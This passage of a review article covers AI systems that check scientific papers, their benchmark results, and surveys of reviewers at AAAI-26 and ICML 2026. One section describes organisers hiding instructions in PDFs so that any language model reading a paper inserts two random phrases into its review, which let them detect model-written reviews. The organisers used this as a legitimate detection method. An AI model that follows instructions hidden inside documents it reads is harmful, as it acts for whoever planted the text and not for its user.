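OpenAIReview improved every model's performance, while 'coarse reduced performance for all four models it ran on. The number of comments doesn't seem to explain the difference. On a separate set of conference papers, 'coarse wrote about six comments per paper with Grok, and OpenAIReview wrote about five with the same model. More likely, agents working on separate sections have trouble detecting when two sections conflict. OpenAIReview's running summary is designed to address that problem, and its largest gains were on errors in the prose. Detection of faulty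 reasoning rose from 37% to 68%.

Nguyen and colleagues run OpenAIReview's public website, so they aren't neutral testers. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have hurt the single prompt's performance more than the pipeline's.

Zubeldia and colleagues also built a pipeline, Skepthical, which has separate modules for general problems, mathematics, numbers and citations. It checks equations with algebra software and arithmetic with Python, and it downloads cited papers to see whether they support the sentences that cite them. On astrophysics papers, it found 70.6% of the planted errors, compared with 61.3% for GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 did slightly better, with 81.1% against 76.7%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

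Skepthical's clearest advantage was on citation errors in astrophysics, where it found 47% of them and no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same instructions and could download papers from arXiv, but it never fetched a cited paper during the astrophysics runs. Skepthical's program fetches cited papers every time. So one benefit of a pipeline is that it ensures a model does checks it can do but tends to skip.

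The rest of Skepthical's advantage is less certain. It uses models from three companies and makes many more calls than a single prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a shorter version of the detailed prompt, which raised GPT-5.5's score in astrophysics to 68.9%, not significantly different from Skepthical's. Skepthical did raise few false alarms. Of its criticisms of unaltered papers, 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were judged clearly false.

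### How FactReview checks a claim

These trials count the errors a reviewer finds but don't measure how often a system tells the reader that a doubtful claim is sound. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *FactReview*. Their three-layer pipeline gives every claim in a paper a status and links it to the evidence.

The first layer works from the paper alone. It checks the writing, figures and reference list, then extracts every claim that can be verified separately. If two parts of a statement need different evidence, it splits them. The software confirms that each claim's source text appears in the paper, marks claims that support the main contribution as core, and records what kind of evidence each claim needs.

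The second layer has four agents:

- The literature agent looks for earlier work that undermines a claim of novelty, and checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them.
- The theory agent redoes the derivations and looks for skipped steps and unstated assumptions.
- The code agent compares the paper's description of its method with the authors' code.
- The experiment agent checks that each conclusion has a matching experiment and that the comparisons are fair.

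The experiment agent also writes a plan for testing claims that only a new run can settle. After the user approves the plan and its estimated cost, the third layer carries it out with the authors' code. If the run fails, an agent can make up to three rounds of repairs to things like file paths and software versions, but can't change the experiment.

A successful run isn't automatically evidence. FactReview counts a result o as evidence about a claim c only if

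(dₒ, mₒ, θₒ) = (d_c, m_c, θ_c),

where d is the dataset, m the metric and θ the model. In the invented paper on image classifiers, "our method is faster" rests on the average time over ten datasets. A new run on the tenth dataset alone might take 12 minutes, as reported, but it wouldn't count because the dataset doesn't match the claim.

Each claim then receives one of four statuses.

| Status | Meaning |
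|---|---|
| Supported | There is enough evidence for the claim |
| Flawed | The evidence shows an error, and no reasonable explanation would change the conclusion |
| Questioned | There is a specific doubt that the authors might resolve, or equally strong evidence on both sides |
| Unverified | There is too little evidence to decide |

This avoids the problem with AutoVerifier's label "Likely Hallucination", because a reader can tell an error in the paper from a lack of evidence.

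A language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and which side it favours, but an ordinary program assigns the status using fixed rules. One rule sets an evidence threshold. If m checks apply to a claim and n of them return enough supporting evidence, the standard setting requires

n ≥ 2m/3, rounded up.

To be marked Supported, a claim with two or three applicable checks must pass two of them. The lenient setting requires only one, and the strict setting requires all of them. At every setting, a claim with an unresolved contradiction cannot be Supported.

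### Three measures

Yue and colleagues compared these statuses with labels from human annotators. Their main measures are

- **false support:** the share of flawed or questioned claims that the system labels Supported
- **coverage:** the share of supported claims that the system also labels Supported
- **issue recall:** the share of flawed or questioned claims that the system labels Flawed or Questioned.

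A system needs both low false support and high coverage to be useful. It could avoid all false support by labelling every claim Unverified, but its coverage would be zero. Accepting every claim would raise both to 100%.

False support and issue recall don't add up to 100%, because a system can also leave a flawed claim Unverified. The benchmark also counts flawed claims that the system misses altogether as Unverified.

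### Results on 300 papers

The benchmark contains 300 papers, including accepted and rejected conference papers, journal articles and papers written by AI. It has 4,033 supported claims and 3,050 flawed or questioned ones.

Yue and colleagues compared FactReview with five other systems. "Direct" is a single call to GPT-5.5 that extracts and assesses the claims. DeepReviewer 2.0 and ReviewGrounder are dedicated reviewing systems. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general agents that received the same instructions as FactReview. Every system could use up to 60 minutes and 10 million tokens per paper.

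| System | False support | Coverage | Issue recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 29.6% | 76.8% | 43.7% |
| DeepReviewer 2.0 | 23.4% | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| ReviewGrounder | 20.7% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Codex is the fairest comparison because it used the same model, instructions and limits as FactReview. Codex cut false support from 29.6% under Direct to 15.3%, and FactReview more than halved that rate. Nearly two thirds of the improvement over Direct was therefore achieved without FactReview's fixed structure. The difference of 8.5 percentage points between Codex and FactReview (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 9.9) is unlikely to be due to chance.

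Caution alone can't explain FactReview's lower false support, although its lower coverage raises that possibility. With the lenient threshold, its coverage rose to 84.7%, higher than Codex's, while its false support was 10.4%, still about a third lower than Codex's.

FactReview's advantage also seems to hold across models and on unfamiliar papers. On a subset of 60 papers, it cut false support from 30.2% to 7.2% with GPT-5.5, and from 26.8% to 8.5% with Claude Opus 5.0. On papers that first appeared after January 2026, which the models are less likely to have seen in training, its false support was 6.2%, compared with 14.2% for Codex.

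### What a "supported" label is worth

False support is the share of flawed claims that a system marks as supported. Readers see only the claims marked as supported, so to work out how many of those are flawed, they also need to know how many claims were flawed to begin with.

Suppose a paper makes 20 claims, of which 15 are sound and 5 are flawed. The table applies the average rates from the benchmark.

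| System | Sound claims marked supported | Flawed claims marked supported | Flawed share of those marked supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15 × 0.768 = 11.5 | 5 × 0.296 = 1.5 | 11% |
| Codex | 15 × 0.817 = 12.3 | 5 × 0.153 = 0.8 | 6% |
| FactReview | 15 × 0.776 = 11.6 | 5 × 0.068 = 0.3 | 3% |

About one in nine of the claims that Direct marked as supported would be flawed, compared with about one in 35 for FactReview. But FactReview would also fail to mark three or four of the sound claims as supported, so a summary that included only supported claims would leave out more than a fifth of the sound ones. A better summary would keep the other claims and attribute them to the authors.

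The shares are higher when more of the claims are flawed. In the benchmark, 43% of the claims that annotators could settle were flawed or questioned. At that rate, the same calculation gives 23% for Direct, 12% for Codex and 6% for FactReview. That 43% is probably higher than the rate in most papers, because Yue and colleagues favoured papers where reviewers had raised many issues, and annotated only selected claims in 240 of the papers.

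### Fixed rules or a model's verdict

Yue and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FactReview to see what each one contributes. In the most revealing test, they kept the claims and evidence the same but had a language model, rather than the program, assign the statuses in the last step. They gave the model the complete rules, and its verdicts still had to pass the evidence threshold.

| Who assigns the status | False support | Coverage |
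|---|---|---|
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview, with a language model | 12.4% | 80.9% |
| FactReview, with a program and the lenient threshold | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| FactReview, with a program and the standard threshold | 6.8% | 77.6% |

Letting the model decide instead of the program nearly doubled false support and lowered issue recall from 76.4% to 71.3%. It also removed about two thirds of FactReview's advantage over Codex in false support. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the program decide, which takes almost no computation. Even with the lenient threshold, the program did better than the model on both measures, so its advantage didn't come only from being stricter.

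The result suggests that a model can collect good evidence and judge each piece, yet still combine those judgements into a verdict that is too favourable. A developer could fix this with little effort by having the model fill in a form for each check and using ordinary code to work out the verdict from the forms. The code can't correct a mistaken judgement about the evidence, though.

Removing the literature agent lowered issue recall by 14.6 points, more than removing any other check did. Removing the review of experimental design raised false support from 6.8% to 12.7%. That review covers problems like the one in the invented paper, whose conclusion is broader than the comparison behind it.

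FactReview normally chooses its checks to suit each paper's claims. In a test on 60 papers, adding checks for secondary claims raised issue recall by 1.3 points but lowered coverage by 1.5 points and slightly increased false support. All versions had the same time and token limits, so the extra checks may have taken resources from more important ones.

### What running the code added

The paper's subtitle emphasises "execution-based claim verification", but only 28 of the 300 papers had code repositories, and even fewer produced useful evidence.

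| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code available | 28 |
| Resources available and software set up | 19 |
| At least one experiment completed | 14 |
| The required measurement obtained | 11 |
| A result that matched the claim's conditions | 8 |

Missing data or model weights were the most common obstacle, affecting 11 papers. Three rounds of repairs helped with some of the others, raising the number of experiments that gave valid results from 24 to 36, out of 56 planned.

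On the 28 papers, running code lowered false support from 8.0% to 6.5% and raised coverage from 76.8% to 80.0%. These papers had 510 flawed or questioned claims, so the drop in false support amounts to about eight claims. That changes false support across all 300 papers by only a quarter of a percentage point, so running code explains very little of the headline result.

FactReview extracted 116 claims from one paper in the benchmark, which presents a system that generates 3D city scenes from text. The authors credited most of the improvement in quality to one module, but their table showed that removing it worsened the error score by 4.49, while removing another module worsened it by 15.38. A checker could find this mismatch by comparing the claim with the table, without running any code.

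FactReview found another problem only by running the code. The paper claimed that users could control the scenes with text, so FactReview requested a "university campus" and an "industrial district" with everything else unchanged. For both, the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures. Direct labelled the claim Supported, while FactReview and Codex labelled it Questioned. Overall, Direct labelled 11 of the paper's 36 flawed or questioned claims Supported, Codex 6 and FactReview 4.

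FactReview's model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average, and the literature check accounted for the largest share. For the 14 papers with a completed experiment, the average total was $14.40, including $10.30 for computing time. That is affordable for a paper that will influence an important decision, but expensive for someone skimming fifty papers.

### Limits of the comparison

FactReview's preparation software proposed the benchmark's initial list of claims, and annotators then removed invalid claims, added missing ones and assigned the correct statuses. This could favour FactReview, because annotators may overlook the same claims as the software and keep the way it divides sentences into claims. The effect on claim extraction seems small, since Codex matched the annotators' lists slightly better than FactReview did (F1 of 85.1% against 84.3%). But the same team built FactReview and the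 benchmark, so results on another group's benchmark would be more convincing.

The correct statuses are uncertain too. Two annotators independently labelled 500 claims and chose the same status for 82.6% of them. A third annotator then settled the differences. FactReview matched the final status 79.2% of the time, so some of its errors may be on claims that people also disagree about.

Direct's prompt asked GPT-5.5 to assess each claim, which invites criticism, and let it answer that a claim was flawed or unverified. An ordinary request for a summary does neither, so the 29.6% doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries present flawed claims as fact. The rate for summaries could well be higher, given how much the wording of a request affects models' behaviour, but Yue and colleagues didn't test it.

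Direct's task was also harder than one a typical user would give a model. The papers with complete lists average about 122 claims each, and Direct had to find and judge them all in one response. It may do better on the dozen claims that matter most to a reader.

### Starting with the abstract

*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design, which checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it and reads the full text only when the abstract can't settle the question. GPT-5.4 first compares the sentence with the cited paper's abstract and answers "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". If the answer is "not enough information", the software searches for the full text, picks the two passages most similar to the sentence, and passes them to GPT-4 for a final verdict.

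They chose the two models for their answering tendencies. On other examples from the same collection, GPT-5.4 was cautious and answered "not enough information" for a third of the sentences that the abstract did support. This is a weakness in a final judge but useful in a first step, where an uncertain answer leads to a closer look. GPT-4 was more balanced, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often gave a definite answer when the evidence was insufficient.

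On 91 test sentences, the system was 86.7% accurate, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 using abstracts alone. The difference is about four sentences, so it could be due to chance. Using the same model for both steps was less accurate, at 81.3% for GPT-4 and 79.1% for GPT-5.4.

The first step settled 61 of the 91 sentences and got 57 right. Of the 30 that went on to the second step, GPT-4 corrected 13, rightly left 9 undecided, wrongly left 1 undecided and changed 7 to a wrong verdict. Some of those 7 may not be real mistakes, because the test's labels are based on abstracts. The test counts a definite verdict as wrong if the abstract leaves the question open, even when the full text answers it.

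The full text isn't always available either. Sadeghi and colleagues found abstracts for 95% of the 412 cited papers in the collection, but full texts for only 81%.

The early exit saves time but makes overclaims harder to catch. The invented paper's abstract contains the words "our method is faster". If another paper cites the invented paper for that claim, GPT-5.4 would probably output "supports" at the first step, and the table would never reach GPT-4.

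## What happens when reviewers and readers use these systems

A pipeline can flag a doubtful claim, but the reader decides what to do about it. Most evidence about readers comes from surveys, which are better at showing what people think of these systems than whether the systems help them catch more errors. A few experiments measured readers' behaviour directly.

### Trust in fluent text

Better wording can make readers trust a paper more, even when the research is the same. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers, most with experience of machine learning research, to rate three abstracts of the same paper. The first was the original, written before ChatGPT existed. The second was the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the third was the model's own, based on the full paper. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness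 and trustworthiness, and the model's own abstracts lowest.

The readers could not reliably tell which abstracts a model had written or edited, though they were confident they could. They also rated abstracts higher when they believed a person had written them. Nobody checked the abstracts against the papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers trusted the abstracts too much.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with right or wrong answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers knew which answers were right. Some answers included an explanation, meaning a few supporting details, and some included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on the answers whether they were right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by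 less, and reduced it on wrong ones.

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. If this also applies to papers, a summary should show conflicting evidence side by side. If a summary of the invented paper on image classifiers repeats "our method is faster" but leaves out the table, readers miss the contradiction that might have made them suspicious.

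### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, which could include someone who checks one answer in twenty.

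Researchers also say they check references, but not consistently. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, 39 of 94 authors said they copy reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) contrasts the figure for copying with the 87% who claimed they always verify AI-generated citations. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, since people also copy reference entries from ordinary databases.

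*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, with 1,486 responses, from ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. About half of the reviewers who responded had used a language model, and 83.7% of those said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully.

That figure is probably too high for reviewers in general. The survey left out people the conference had caught breaking its rules on language models. It also overrepresented winners of the conference's top reviewer award, who made up 41% of those who answered a question about awards but 25% of all reviewers. These winners were more likely to report extremely careful checking.

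To enforce the conference's rules on model use, organisers hid instructions in the PDFs for any language model reading the paper to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. Both phrases appeared in about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews by people who were allowed limited use of a model, and in 1.5% of the 53,000 by people who were not. In roughly 1,800 reviews, then, the reviewer left in words that a model had added for reasons unrelated to the paper. Some of these reviewers may have checked the substance and overlooked a harmless phrase. Reviewers who checked nothing would have escaped detection if their model ignored the hidden instructions.

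### Showing the evidence for each claim

If readers don't check because it takes too long, software could put the evidence next to each claim. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two texts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They edited one using an ordinary chat interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers, and the other using PaperTrail, which splits the chat model's answers into claims, matches them with claims and evidence in the papers, and shows which relevant claims the answer left out.

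| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on its text (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but those in reliance and confidence were not. PaperTrail made people more sceptical of the model without making them change more of its text.

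Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated reliance as

1 − d / max(n, m),

where d is the number of words a participant added, deleted or replaced, and n and m are the lengths of the text before and after editing. Common words such as "the" don't count. A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing.

This measures how much people edited, not how well. Suppose a text of 150 counted words includes "our method is faster". Inserting "on one dataset of ten" corrects the main error but adds only three counted words, so the score is 1 − 3/153 = 0.98, almost the same as with no editing. A participant who checked everything and found nothing wrong would score 1.

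The conditions also discouraged checking. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per text, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". But the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the interface. These people may have relied on the model most.

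A reader who used every feature of PaperTrail could still repeat an overclaim. PaperTrail treats the papers' claims as correct, so it can reveal fabrications and omissions, but it would match an overclaim such as "our method is faster" to the same claim in the abstract.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

At AAAI-26, thousands of authors and reviewers saw the 22,977 reviews written by the conference's AI pipeline. Each AI review was clearly labelled and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. It gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer.

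Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The table compares the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

| Aspect of the review | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors accurately | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
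| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Of the respondents, 53.9% considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members who rated an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would likely have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

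Fabricated references, a common fault of earlier models, were also rare in the AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found one error, a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

### What the survey can show

The survey received 5,834 responses, but only 2,009 were about AI reviews. Even if each was about a different review, they would cover less than 9% of the AI reviews. Responding was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The ICML organisers could at least compare respondents' awards with those of all reviewers, and the two groups differed considerably.

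Different mixes of people also rated the two kinds of review. Committee members gave 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews. If every author rated every review 0 and every committee member rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind. The difference in raters can't explain the whole result, because Biswas and colleagues also compared ratings within each group and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But authors had a reason to rate human reviews more harshly, since only human reviewers could recommend rejecting their papers.

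Respondents' ratings are good evidence of whether they find a review clear, tedious or helpful, but weaker evidence of whether its criticisms are correct, because respondents may not have checked them. The system's results on planted errors better support the claim that it finds technical errors than these ratings do.

The 13.8% is hard to interpret. A review might leave someone's opinion unchanged because the review was wrong, because it matched what they already thought, or because they ignored it. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the changed opinions became more accurate.

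Kim, Deng and colleagues report that in a randomised study at the ICLR 2025 conference, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback on their reviews revised them. Judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

### Opinion against outcome at ICML

ICML 2026 also ran an experiment that shows how far users' opinions can differ from measured results. Of the reviewers who had used a language model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews. The conference had randomly assigned some papers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text.

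The policies made little difference. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversaw the papers rated the reviews 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. When the conference randomly assigned reviewers instead of papers to the two policies, the difference in rated quality disappeared.

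The experiment compared a policy that allowed reviewers to use a model with one that banned it. Even under the ban, detection software classified only about half of a sample of reviews as written by people. The effect of using a model could therefore be larger than the measured effect of being allowed to use one.

Area chairs' ratings aren't a perfect measure of quality either. Longer reviews got higher ratings, and in an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, people gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. The same preference could have raised the AAAI-26 ratings for thoroughness.

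Observational studies have found larger effects. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites research on ICLR 2024 in which AI-assisted reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same paper, and papers that received one were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The ICML experiment found no sign of this, but its margin of error for acceptance was about 2 points and the policies changed only some reviewers' behaviour, so it can't rule out a small effect.

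### FactReview's studies with reviewers

Yue and colleagues tested whether FactReview's reports help people find problems. Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers from the FactReview benchmark. Three different students reviewed each paper: one without help, one with a report from the general agent Codex, and one with a report from FactReview. The researchers timed each review from opening the paper to submitting the review, including any time spent reading a report.

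| Help | Issues found per paper | Minutes per paper | Issues per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
| Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 | 12.6 |
| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 | 22.7 |

Students with a FactReview report found 68% more issues than those without help, in about a quarter of the time. Codex's report accounted for most of the time saved, but less than half of the additional issues found.

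The design has several strengths. Every paper appeared in all three conditions, the students had not seen the papers before, and the people who counted the issues didn't know what help each student had received. But the confidence intervals account only for differences between papers. The study also had only ten students, and its results may not apply to experienced reviewers, who might find more issues on their own and be slower to accept a report's conclusions.

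The count may favour FactReview. An issue counted only if it was on the benchmark's list of flawed or questioned claims, which FactReview's own software first drafted. A student who found a real problem missing from that list got no credit. The study also didn't report how many incorrect criticisms the students submitted. A report that helped them find four more real issues would look just as good in the table if it also led them to make four incorrect criticisms.

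A separate test gives some idea of how often FactReview's findings are wrong. Students judged findings that were absent from the unaided reviews, first from the paper alone and then with the system's evidence. They accepted 84.6% of FactReview's findings and 72.9% of Codex's. They rejected some of the rest and could not settle others. FactReview also covered 77.2% of the confirmed issues in the unaided reviews, so a reader who relied only on its report would miss nearly a quarter of them.

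### Faster checking or less checking?

The students saved more than an hour per paper with FactReview. They might have spent less time searching for evidence because the report showed where it was, or they might have accepted the report's conclusions without checking. Yue and colleagues told the students to inspect the evidence for every finding they included, but did not measure whether the students did so.

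Reviewers had little time for careful checking. The benchmark papers with complete lists average about 122 claims, so 24.8 minutes allows about 12 seconds per claim, including the time to read the paper. Checking only the 9.4 issues in the final review would allow about two and a half minutes for each.

The students don't seem to have simply copied the report, though. The 36 papers came from a group of 60 that, judging from the benchmark's totals, averages at least 23 flawed or questioned claims per paper. FactReview flagged 77% of these claims across the 60 papers, so an average report probably contained at least 17 genuine issues. The students submitted about half that many. They may have selected the issues they could confirm, combined several into one, or stopped reading.

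Readers benefit most from help with claims they can't judge alone, but they are also least likely to notice a mistake on those claims. In another part of the study, students listed and assessed claims before seeing any report, and left 53.6% of them unverified. FactReview reached a verdict on about two thirds of the claims the students could not settle.

Some ICML reviewers noticed this kind of influence. One wrote that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Under the permissive policy, 40.7% of reviewers used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor prohibited.

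Unaided reviewers also miss errors. In an earlier experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted. A reader who checks less but starts with a good report could still catch more errors than one who works alone.

Researchers could test whether reports replace checking by planting false findings in them and counting how many reach the final review. If reviewers remove most of the false findings and keep the real ones, the reports save time by making checking faster. If reviewers keep both, the time saved comes from trusting the report instead of checking it.

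### Small faults and the main one

A thorough report can make a serious problem harder to find. In 320 written comments on the AAAI-26 pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Many people also complained that the reviews were nitpicky and too long. One author, who otherwise praised the review, wrote that it "leaned toward exhaustive checklists".

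For the invented paper, a report might list a missing axis label, two typos, an outdated reference and the fact that the new method is faster on only one of ten datasets. A reader who repeats only the four minor issues raises more issues than one who mentions only the speed result, but misses the important one. The main comparison in FactReview's study doesn't account for this difference, because it gives every issue equal weight.

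FactReview's reports are designed to reduce this risk. They open with the most important problems, then list flawed claims before questioned, unverified and supported ones. Problems with writing, figures and references follow. This order should help, but the study didn't test it separately. The report on the 3D city scenes paper covered 116 claims.

Some decision-makers may never read the full list. Of the 72 area chairs at ICML who described how they used a language model, 46% had it help combine the views of different reviewers. The summary of the reviews could then omit a serious flaw that the first report included.
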